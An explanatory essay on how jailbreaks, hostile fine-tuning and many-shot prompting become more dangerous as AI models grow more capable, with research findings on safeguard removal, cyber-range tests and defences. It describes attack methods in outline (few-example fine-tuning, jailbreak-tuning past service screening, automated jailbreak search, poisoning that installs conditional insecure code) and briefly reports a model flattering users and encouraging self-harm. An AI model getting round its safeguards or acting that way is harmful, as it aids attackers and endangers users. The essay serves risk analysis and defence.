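# Attack and elicitation techniques that become more dangerous as AI models improve

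## How can a technique that is harmless today become dangerous later?

Attack techniques bypass or remove the protections on an AI model, and elicitation techniques bring out abilities that a model doesn't show at first. Researchers publish both, mostly to help developers find weaknesses and measure what their models can do. Many of these techniques do almost no harm when first discovered, because the models available at the time have little dangerous ability. The same technique may do a lot of harm when someone applies it to a stronger model a year or two later.

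A safeguard is any protection meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as breaking into computer networks or making a pathogen more dangerous. One example is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Another is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and blocks some of them.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The attacker changes only the model's input, not its parameters, which are the numbers set by training. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so the attacker doesn't have to find a new method for each one. Jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness form a jailbreak family, even when their wording differs, so a developer who blocks one wording may not block the rest of the family.

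Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples. Companies routinely use it to fit a model to a particular job, but it can also undo the model's refusal training. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so an attacker needs some way to change them. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, and the developer has no classifier between the user and the model.

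Elicitation means getting a model to show abilities it doesn't display by default. One way to do this is with a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working through long tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculator app that improves a model's mathematics. A scaffold is not hostile in itself. It makes a model more capable at tasks it already accepts, and an ambitious attacker may want to combine it with jailbreaks or hostile fine-tuning, which make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

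### A method compared with a dangerous fact

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or possible spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard because the specific details create the risk. An idea hazard can create risk without details. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that it is possible makes imitation more likely. An attention hazard arises when someone points to potent material that is already public, which saves an adversary from having to search for it.

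Publishing an attack technique can create a hazard by releasing data, conveying an idea, or drawing attention. The exact text of a jailbreak is data. The finding that fine-tuning can undo refusal training is an idea, and a competent reader could act on it without seeing the training examples. A survey that ranks known jailbreaks by strength draws attention to the strongest ones. Leaving the prompts out of a paper therefore reduces the hazard but may not remove it.

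Unlike the genome of a virus, a jailbreak does not describe anything dangerous, and it is useless without a model to run it on. Any harm comes from the model's output, so it makes little sense to rate a jailbreak's severity without specifying the model.

Published facts can also become more dangerous as technology improves, so they differ less from techniques than it first seems. Bostrom gives the example of the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus, which are in the public domain and grow more worrying as DNA synthesis machines get better and easier to obtain. But better machines make these viruses easier to produce but no deadlier, whereas the harm a jailbreak can do increases because a more capable model can provide more harmful help. A jailbreak can also stop working if the developer retrains the model or adds a classifier, while a published genome stays correct. A jailbreak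 can therefore become less effective while the harm it can do when it works increases, and these two trends have to be assessed separately to see which is stronger.

### Three factors of expected harm

Bengio and colleagues define risk in general as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. For a technique it helps to split the matter a little further:

*expected harm = chance that the technique works × capability gain × use*

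Researchers usually measure a technique's chance of working by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which the technique gets the model to comply.

Capability gain is what the technique lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. A jailbreak that extracts a paragraph any library could supply has zero capability gain, even if it works every time. Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole models, using the term "marginal risk" for how much a model's release raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

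Use is how many people apply the technique, and how often. Publication affects use the most, but Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that published research helps attackers only as far as they can understand and apply it, and that the most skilled attackers might have found it on their own. The people who gain most are between these extremes, in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. A ready-made tool extends this zone to people who could never have followed the published research.

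Suppose somebody finds a technique and attackers keep trying it on successor models, which are later, more capable models to which an existing technique might apply. Developers improve their safeguards with each generation, so the technique works less and less often. The numbers are invented, the unit of capability gain is arbitrary, and use stays constant at 1.

| Model generation | Chance that the technique works | Capability gain | Use | Expected harm |
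|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Third | 0.4 | 20 | 1 | 8 |

The technique works four times in five on the first model but does no harm. On the third model it works less than half the time, yet it does six to seven times as much harm as on the second. Someone tracking only the success rate would see the technique becoming less effective and miss the increase in harm.

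If use stays constant, expected harm rises whenever capability gain grows by a larger factor than the success rate shrinks. Between the second and third generations, the gain grows tenfold while the success rate falls by only a third. To hold harm at 1.2 on the third model, the developer would have to reduce the success rate to 0.06 or cut use to 15 per cent of its former level. The example gives only one value per generation, but a technique's total harm also depends on how long each model stays in use.

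The formula is crude, partly because its factors affect each other. A more capable model attracts more attackers, which raises use, but it also gives its developer a stronger reason to invest in safeguards, which lowers the success rate. An average over requests can also mislead, because a determined attacker tries again. If each attempt had an independent 40 per cent chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 92 per cent of the time. Real attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent, and a developer may close the account after the second, so the attacker's overall chance is probably lower than 92 per cent, though it may well be higher than 40 per cent.

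The more serious doubt is that capability gain may not rise from one generation to the next. If an open-weight model with no working safeguards can already do what the attacker wants, then jailbreaking a commercial model adds nothing for that purpose, however capable the commercial model is. The jump from 2 to 20 depends on the best guarded models staying well ahead of everything an attacker can get elsewhere.

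### How fast the ability behind safeguards has grown

A tenfold jump in one generation may look contrived. Recent tests of hacking ability make it look less so.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), reported on tests with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April 2026 the institute had found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network and includes a route in that its designers planted for models to find. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the security firm SpecterOps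 helped build it and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months, and the institute's chief executive had expected the range to hold for much longer than it did.

The institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time. Successful runs also became faster and cheaper. Constantin gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower price, more people can afford to attempt the attack.

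The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, and in the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public deployment. Testing without safeguards is still the right way to judge what a technique might release, because it shows roughly what an attacker would get from a method that removed them completely. In the institute's attempts, such a method would have let an attacker compromise this network every time with either Astra model, but never with GPT-5.6 Sol.

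Safeguards improved over the same period. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that gets through fell nearly fivefold, from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent. OpenAI also tests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, so an old jailbreak probably works less well than a new one. These two real models show the same pattern as the table, with the success rate falling as ability rises. However, one cannot simply multiply the figures, because an attacker would need the model to cooperate through a break-in that takes many hours, which is much more than agreeing to one request.

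Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test's other limits. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no active defenders, so the runs provide no evidence that a model could escape notice on a network with a security team. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, and getting that foothold is a large part of a real attack. The range is also smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less network to get through.

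Some of the limits may mean that the results understate what the models can do. According to Thesis9, the institute regards the results as a lower bound on the Astra models' abilities. It also allows that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget, or different prompting. If so, part of the gap between none and all is due to elicitation, and a better scaffold might have narrowed it.

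The test made no comparison with other tools, so it measured ability but not capability gain, which is ability minus what the attacker could have done anyway. A skilled human team might also compromise Zero Energy, but the institute did not test one. Few would-be attackers have such a team, though, and fewer could hire one for $168. For most of them the gain is probably large, at least until a model without working safeguards can do the same.

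### The question for disclosure

A researcher might find the technique in the table while the first model is the best available. If the researcher publishes, developers can study the weakness and perhaps repair it before it becomes dangerous. But attackers could read the paper too, and they would still have it when the third model arrives.

Shevlane and Dafoe note that when the potential harm is greater, disclosure can do more to help or hurt security, so the prospect of stronger models does not settle what a researcher should do. If later models are dangerous, a warning does more good if it leads to a lasting fix and more harm if it doesn't. They also ask whether a weakness is fundamental to a system or superficial, and whether one party can fix it centrally. A company that runs its own model can change it for everyone at once, but nobody can do that for copies of an open-weight model that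 people have already downloaded.

As early as 2020, when the model in dispute was GPT-2, Shevlane and Dafoe urged AI researchers not to fit their publication norms too closely to the technology of the day. But researchers can only test a technique on models that already exist, so the capability gain of 20 and the success rate of 0.4 are both forecasts. Should the researcher decide based on the harm the technique can do with current models, or the harm to expect once their successors arrive?

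## Does fine-tuning still strip safeguards from stronger models?

Fine-tuning's chance of success is fairly easy to forecast. Researchers have used it to strip refusal training from finished models since 2023, and it has kept working almost as reliably as the models improved. The harm it can do therefore depends mostly on the model an attacker applies it to, and the capability gain is harder to forecast.

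Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model in private, on their own or rented computers. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models. The customer sends in examples, and the company trains a private copy of the model and runs it for the customer. The company can therefore screen the examples, test the copy and switch it off.

### Why refusal training comes off so easily

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Refusal training comes later, is much smaller, and leaves the model's knowledge of dangerous subjects mostly intact. An attacker therefore needs very little fine-tuning, because it only has to make the model answer again instead of refusing, not teach it biology or hacking.

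In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that about ten harmful examples were enough to undo a model's refusal training, and that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken it too. Lermen and colleagues undid the refusal training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing, as Toh and Jain (2026) recount in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Neither result did much harm, since the models of 2023 had little dangerous ability even without their safeguards.

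Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured willingness and knowledge separately in five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They counted how often each model complied with dangerous biology requests, and tested its knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related biology, harmless enough that models rarely refuse to answer. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests, while versions fine-tuned to remove their safeguards complied with up to 95 per cent. Scores on the knowledge test barely changed. They also barely changed when the researchers removed refusal without training, by editing out the internal signal most closely associated with it. These results suggest that refusal is largely separate from what a model knows.

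Their rough measure of effective dangerous capability is the compliance rate multiplied by the knowledge score. These resemble the first two factors in the formula for expected harm. The "safety gap" is how much that measure rises when someone removes the safeguards, and it widens with model size. Knowledge scores ran from about 55 per cent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 per cent for the largest, but blind guessing would score about 25 per cent on a test with four options. After a correction for guessing, the smallest model knew about 40 per cent of the answers and the largest about 80 per cent. With safeguards in place, effective dangerous capability stayed below 0.05 for most of the models, whatever their size, so a developer who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no change while the dangerous knowledge doubled.

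After fine-tuning removed their safeguards, the models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions, but the loss shrank as the models got larger. An attacker who strips a stronger model therefore gets more knowledge and loses less quality.

The measure can overstate the danger, because a model that does well on textbook questions may still give bad instructions for a dangerous task. Dombrowski and colleagues tested only two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and neither had safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning.

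### Do larger and newer models give way faster?

Model size could also affect how readily the technique works. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on harmless data mixed with a small share of harmful examples. They did this for three kinds of bad behaviour and scored how much of each the models had picked up, from 0 to 1. The table shows how these scores varied with model size at the end of training. A positive slope means larger models picked up more of the behaviour. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if size made no difference.

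| Behaviour | Change in score per unit of log size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Writing insecure code under a chosen condition | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher for answering harmful requests, a noticeable but modest increase. The trend for political bias became statistically significant only late in training, and the trend for insecure code never did.

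One series, Google's Gemma 2, reversed the trend, with larger versions picking up less bad behaviour than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may come from distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Alternatively, the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually easy to corrupt, and the larger ones typical. Without Gemma 2, the trend is statistically significant in almost every case. But dropping an exception after seeing the results inevitably makes the trend look stronger, so the figures that include Gemma 2 are more reliable.

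It is unclear whether fine-tuning removes larger models' refusals faster because those refusals are more fragile or because larger models learn everything faster. Finding out would require comparing how quickly models of different sizes learn harmful and harmless behaviour. Until then, faster learning in general seems the simpler explanation. Speed hardly matters to an attacker who has the weights, because they can train for longer. It matters more on a company's fine-tuning service, where the harmful examples have to be few enough to escape notice.

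In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used commercial fine-tuning services to attack nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their strongest method trained a model to comply with requests that used a particular jailbreak. They scored the models' answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible to the person asking). GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after fine-tuning on plain harmful examples, whereas the models scored close to 1 after the strongest method. The prompt-only jailbreaks they tested scored below 0.6. The attack got past the screening for harmful fine-tuning on both OpenAI's service and the Amazon service that hosted Anthropic's model.

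Fine-tuning was also cheap, at about $50 on average for a closed model. Removing GPT-4.1's safeguards, when it was OpenAI's newest fine-tunable model, took ten minutes of engineering and less than an hour in all. Three of the four OpenAI models that Murphy and colleagues checked scored about the same on a general knowledge test after the attack, while GPT-4.1 mini scored lower. In separate tests on two small open-weight models, as few as ten harmful examples removed almost all refusals, which is about the number Qi and colleagues had needed two years earlier.

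In several cases the newer models were more vulnerable than the older ones, as with Gemini 2.0 Flash compared with Gemini 1.5 Flash. This is weak evidence of a trend because the sample had only nine models, only one of them was from Anthropic, and the strongest attack pushed scores so close to the top of the scale that they had little room to differ. The results do show that the newer fine-tunable models of 2025 had not become resistant.

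All of these experiments come from overlapping teams at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. They use an automatic grader that scores answers on how specific and convincing they are, not on whether they are correct. A fluent but wrong answer about a pathogen would score well despite being useless. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals than that the resulting answers are dangerous.

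### How far can a well-funded attacker push a model?

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker access to what the model can already do. An attacker with enough money might also train the model to get better at dangerous tasks. OpenAI tested this possibility on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's most effective in-house training methods.

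Their anti-refusal training brought refusals close to zero while keeping the model's scores on benchmarks such as a graduate-level science test. This is independent support for the FAR.AI results. They also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, including practice in searching the web, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. They compared these versions with o3, a strong closed model from OpenAI, and on the biology tests also with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

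Harmful ability in biology rose substantially. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the approximate score for human experts. Most of the improvement across the biology tests came from removing refusals and adding the web browser. The fine-tuned model was still no better overall than the best closed models of the time. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own four tests and scored lower on the other three. On four outside tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was also still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

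The hacking version hardly improved. It did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but within the margin of error, and in the simulated networks every model scored zero without hints. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Its failures were mostly general, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools or giving up too early on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would tend to expose an intruder on a live network.

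This reassuring result may not last. Narrow training in hacking couldn't make up for gpt-oss's lack of general ability to carry out long tasks, but a successor might already have that ability. The closed Astra models have enough of it to get through Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. If an open-weight model reaches the same level, an attacker won't need a million-dollar training run to overcome the failures that held gpt-oss back, and might only need to remove any refusals.

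OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, which OpenAI also counted in favour of release.

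Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so the comparison overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was. But their training data were fairly small and their scaffolds simple, so a more thorough attacker might have drawn more capability from gpt-oss. They also acknowledge a deeper problem with comparing a new model only to its rivals, which is that small increases in dangerous capability can add up. If each new open-weight model is 3 points better at something dangerous than the last, no single release looks like a large step, but ten releases add 30 points, and a developer who considers only what the latest one adds may never find a reason to stop.

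Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release tests of hostile fine-tuning.

### Can developers make a safeguard that lasts?

Developers can try to make a finished model harder to retrain, or they can keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start.

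One form of tamper-resistant training simulates hostile fine-tuning during a model's development and adjusts the parameters until the simulated attack stops working. Developers of such methods often report that they withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of hostile examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack these methods, the best last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the parameters. Ordinary refusal training fails within dozens of steps, as does unlearning, which tries to delete particular knowledge from a finished model.

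These defences fail partly because developers prepare a model for a narrow class of attacks, and attackers are free to choose others. Methods that hold up longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, so developers competing for users will be reluctant to adopt them. So many defences have failed when outsiders attacked them that a new one deserves little trust until someone other than its inventors has tried to break it.

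Filtering the pretraining data has a better record. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material about biological threats before training began. They report that the resulting models were over ten times more resistant to hostile fine-tuning than models with existing defences added after pretraining. This makes sense because the attacker has to teach the model the subject, rather than use a little training to bring back what it already learned. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues also rank filtering among the most durable defences available, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

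However, the tenfold figure comes from the method's inventors, and ten times as much resistance may still not be much. If a good defence added after pretraining lasts several hundred fine-tuning steps, a tenfold improvement means several thousand. Casper and colleagues, some of whom co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding good training material on the missing subject could be a more serious obstacle, but nobody has established how much it would slow an attacker down.

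Partial filtering of training data may achieve nothing. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology-related data sets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way, and found the two about equally good at biology. This suggests that a model can learn much the same from half as many documents, but it doesn't show how well thorough filtering would work. Larger models that learn more from each example may need even stricter filtering, though researchers have not yet settled this.

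O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model could also answer questions about biological threats when they supplied a text containing the answer. An attacker could therefore add a search tool or a folder of papers instead of retraining the model. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and a model that lacks knowledge of a field may also search it less effectively, but researchers have not tested this directly in large models. If newer models get better at applying unfamiliar material, filtering will protect less than it does now.

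Filtering training data works best when a developer can remove most of a scientific field, and less well for simple tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking is difficult to filter because finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it. A developer who removed the offensive material would probably lose much of the defensive material too. The most promising defence against fine-tuning may therefore be least effective for hacking, where the AI Security Institute's tests show such rapid progress.

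### Released weights stay released

In April 2025, outside testers found that an updated GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer can publish an improved version of an open-weight model but can't make anyone install it, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one. Once a method for stripping safeguards from an open-weight model is public, it will therefore keep working on that model indefinitely.

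Most attackers don't need to know the method. A skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and upload the result, and people who have never trained a model can download and run it. Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. This makes the use factor in the formula for expected harm hard to reduce, since leaving the method out of a paper does little to limit use when other people are distributing the modified models. Hardware limits use more, at least for the largest models. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

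A developer's last real chance to intervene comes before it publishes a model's weights. In 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It gave access first to vetted security partners, then to more users through its own service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems and lets it stop before publishing the weights, but it does not help with faults discovered afterward.

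How soon this becomes dangerous depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months, and more recent estimates range from 3 to 12 months depending on the ability. If hacking follows the same pattern, an open-weight model that can do what the Astra models did on Zero Energy will probably appear during 2027. Closed models can also help open ones catch up. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that fine-tuning an open model on a safeguarded model's outputs can raise its harmful ability, and that the effect grew with each stronger model release they tried.

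Jailbreaks matter mainly for closed models that are still more capable than open-weight ones. If an open-weight model with its safeguards removed can already do a task, jailbreaking a closed model for that task adds nothing.

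## Do jailbreaks carry over to stronger successor models?

An attacker who needs a capability that only the best closed models have must get past safeguards that the developer can change at any time. Developers also replace these models every few months. Whether an old jailbreak works on the new model depends largely on what the attacker has kept: an exact prompt, knowledge of a jailbreak family, or a program that writes new prompts automatically.

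### Prompts, families and automated procedures

Once an exact jailbreak prompt circulates, developers can easily block it by training the next model to refuse it or a classifier to recognise it. For a large test of safeguards, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, drew on jailbreaks from papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of these instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the widely shared wordings. In their experience, a jailbreak's underlying mechanism carries over to new models, rather than its exact wording.

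*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested whether a jailbreak prompt that had appeared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, also worked on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but complied every time when the old prompt was used unchanged. Evidently, the exact same prompt can keep working on the next generation of a model if the developer doesn't effectively block it.

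A jailbreak family usually keeps working longer than any one wording of it. A model may refuse a request in plain English but fail to recognize the same request when it is encoded or placed inside a story. To block the whole family, the developer has to fix the underlying weakness, which may be hard to separate from something users want, such as the model's willingness to role-play or work with unusual formats.

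Blocking the jailbreak prompts that an automated procedure has already written does not stop it from writing new ones. In PAIR, for example, one language model writes a jailbreak, receives the target's response and a judge's score, and then tries again. The attacker can also swap in a better attacking model when one comes out. The drawback is that each new target needs a fresh search.

The resistance scores in *aiXamine* (2026) can be compared across model generations. They run from 0 to 100, with higher scores indicating greater resistance. The first two columns cover fixed attacks and the third covers PAIR.

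| Earlier and later model | Direct jailbreaks | Encoded requests | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 84.2 → 98.8 | 64.9 → 96.8 | 5 → 75 |
| Claude 3.5 → Claude 4.5 | 99.1 → 99.5 | 71.6 → 99.9 | 41 → 96 |
| Grok 3 → Grok 4.1 | 68.4 → 99.1 | 73.7 → 97.1 | 0 → 38 |

The fixed attacks almost stopped working on the later models. PAIR also became less effective, but it still succeeded against Grok 4.1 more than half the time and against GPT-5 fairly often.

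### An attack that uses the model's own ability

In each of these pairs, the later model was both more capable and harder to jailbreak, but greater capability can also help the attacker. The best-documented case is many-shot jailbreaking, which depends on the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the typical window at the start of 2023 held about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models could take in a million or more, the length of several long novels.

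The attacker uses this space for a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real request. Anil, Durmus and colleagues found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the paper behind Anthropic's announcement, that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On questions that probed for malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for all five models they compared, from four developers.

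Many-shot jailbreaking works through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. People often use this ability, for example by showing a model a few translations before asking for another. The attack instead gives the model a pattern to continue in which the assistant never refuses.

Anil and colleagues measured how unlikely a model was to give a particular harmful answer, using the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. This number, *L*, is large when the answer is improbable and falls towards zero as it becomes certain. It followed a power law in the number of examples, *n*:

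*L = C × n^(−α) + K*

Here *C* sets the model's initial resistance, *α* sets how quickly the examples reduce it, and *K* is a floor that no number of examples can get below. Performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, improved with the number of examples in the same way. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the jailbreak and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism.

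The researchers then attacked models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. Larger models tended to have a larger *α*, so the attack needed fewer examples to reach the same chance of a harmful answer. These models were all from the same generation, so the comparison doesn't show that a later model with better safety training would be easier to break.

Better safety training seemed to offer little help at first. Ordinary refusal training, and even training on examples of the attack itself, raised *C* but left *α* almost unchanged, so an attacker could compensate with a longer prompt. If *K* is zero, doubling *C* means the attacker needs 2^(1/*α*) times as many examples, which is four times as many when *α* is 0.5 but only twice as many when *α* is 1. This kind of defence therefore helps less on a model that learns faster from its prompt.

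Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked much better. When Anil and colleagues added warning text before and after the prompt, the attack success rate fell from 61 per cent to 2 per cent. Another defence, which put examples of refusals at the front, only reduced it to 54 per cent. The 2 per cent figure comes from requests about deception, with 205 examples in the prompt. The researchers had not yet checked how much the warnings would interfere with normal use. A company that runs its own model can add such text to every prompt, but someone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

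A year later, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), which shares a co-author with the earlier paper, showed that training could work better than the earlier results suggested. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 4,000 examples, some of them many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal. The training greatly flattened the slope, and on some of their data sets removed it. It essentially eliminated successful jailbreaks at the longest prompts they tested, and the model could still learn harmless tasks from examples. The results may differ partly because these training attacks contained up to 65 examples, while the earlier ones contained at most ten.

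Ackerman and Panickssery tested one small model with prompts of at most 8,192 tokens. For one data set, they projected that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which fits easily into a modern context window. Developers can probably suppress many-shot jailbreaking by combining training with checks on the prompt. But for other reasons, they also keep lengthening context windows and making models learn faster from examples in the prompt, and both changes help the attack slightly.

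### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

Many jailbreaks depend on outwitting the model, through role-play, persuasion or a gradual approach to the forbidden subject. Here a more capable target might do better, because it is more likely to recognise what the user is after. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this idea by having language models attack one another. (Red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

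The researchers used PAIR and three similar procedures on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, with 29 different targets. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of the first 50 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A request counted as a success if any attempt worked. Models with refusal training tend to refuse to write jailbreaks, so the researchers first fine-tuned the attacker models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. Because this kind of fine-tuning works reliably on open-weight models, it also helps people attack closed ones.

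Capability here means a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Targets with higher scores were harder to break, and success fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in social sciences such as psychology, and less strongly with those in science and engineering. That makes sense if the attacks work by persuasion, though models that are good at one subject tend to be good at the others too.

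For a given target, attack success followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, in the capability gap. A much stronger attacker nearly always succeeds and a much weaker one seldom does, with a steep change in between. Panfilov and colleagues first converted each score *p*, as a fraction between 0 and 1, with the logit function:

*logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))*

The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. The median curve across the targets was then

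*logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79*

An attacker exactly as capable as its target would succeed on about 31 per cent of requests.

They used this curve to forecast how often human attackers would succeed, assuming that humans would score 0.898 on the test. The formula gives the following success rates for four target scores.

| Target's score | Predicted success for a human attacker |
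|---|---|
| 0.62 | 89% |
| 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.90 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 11% |

The strongest attacking model in the study scored about 0.62. If the forecast is right, jailbreaking models by hand will get steadily harder.

But a test score describes a human attacker poorly. Someone who finds a trick that works on one request will try it on the next, whereas the four procedures attacked every request separately. The formula is also very sensitive near the top of the scale. A rise in the target's score from 0.95 to 0.98 would cut predicted success from 11 per cent to 2 per cent, although three more points on an academic test may be very weak evidence of how well a model detects deception.

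It is also hard to separate the effects of capability and safety work using the curve, because newer models have usually had more of both. The three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, which suggests that safety work matters a great deal. Llama 2 was so cautious that it sometimes refused harmless requests, while the small Llama 3 appears to have had training against attacks of this kind. Later Llama models lost some of that advantage and returned to the general trend.

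*aiXamine* reports more recent exceptions. Gemini 3 scored only 20 against PAIR, while Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, scored 99. Greater ability may help a model work out what a user wants, but the developer still has to train it to refuse harmful requests.

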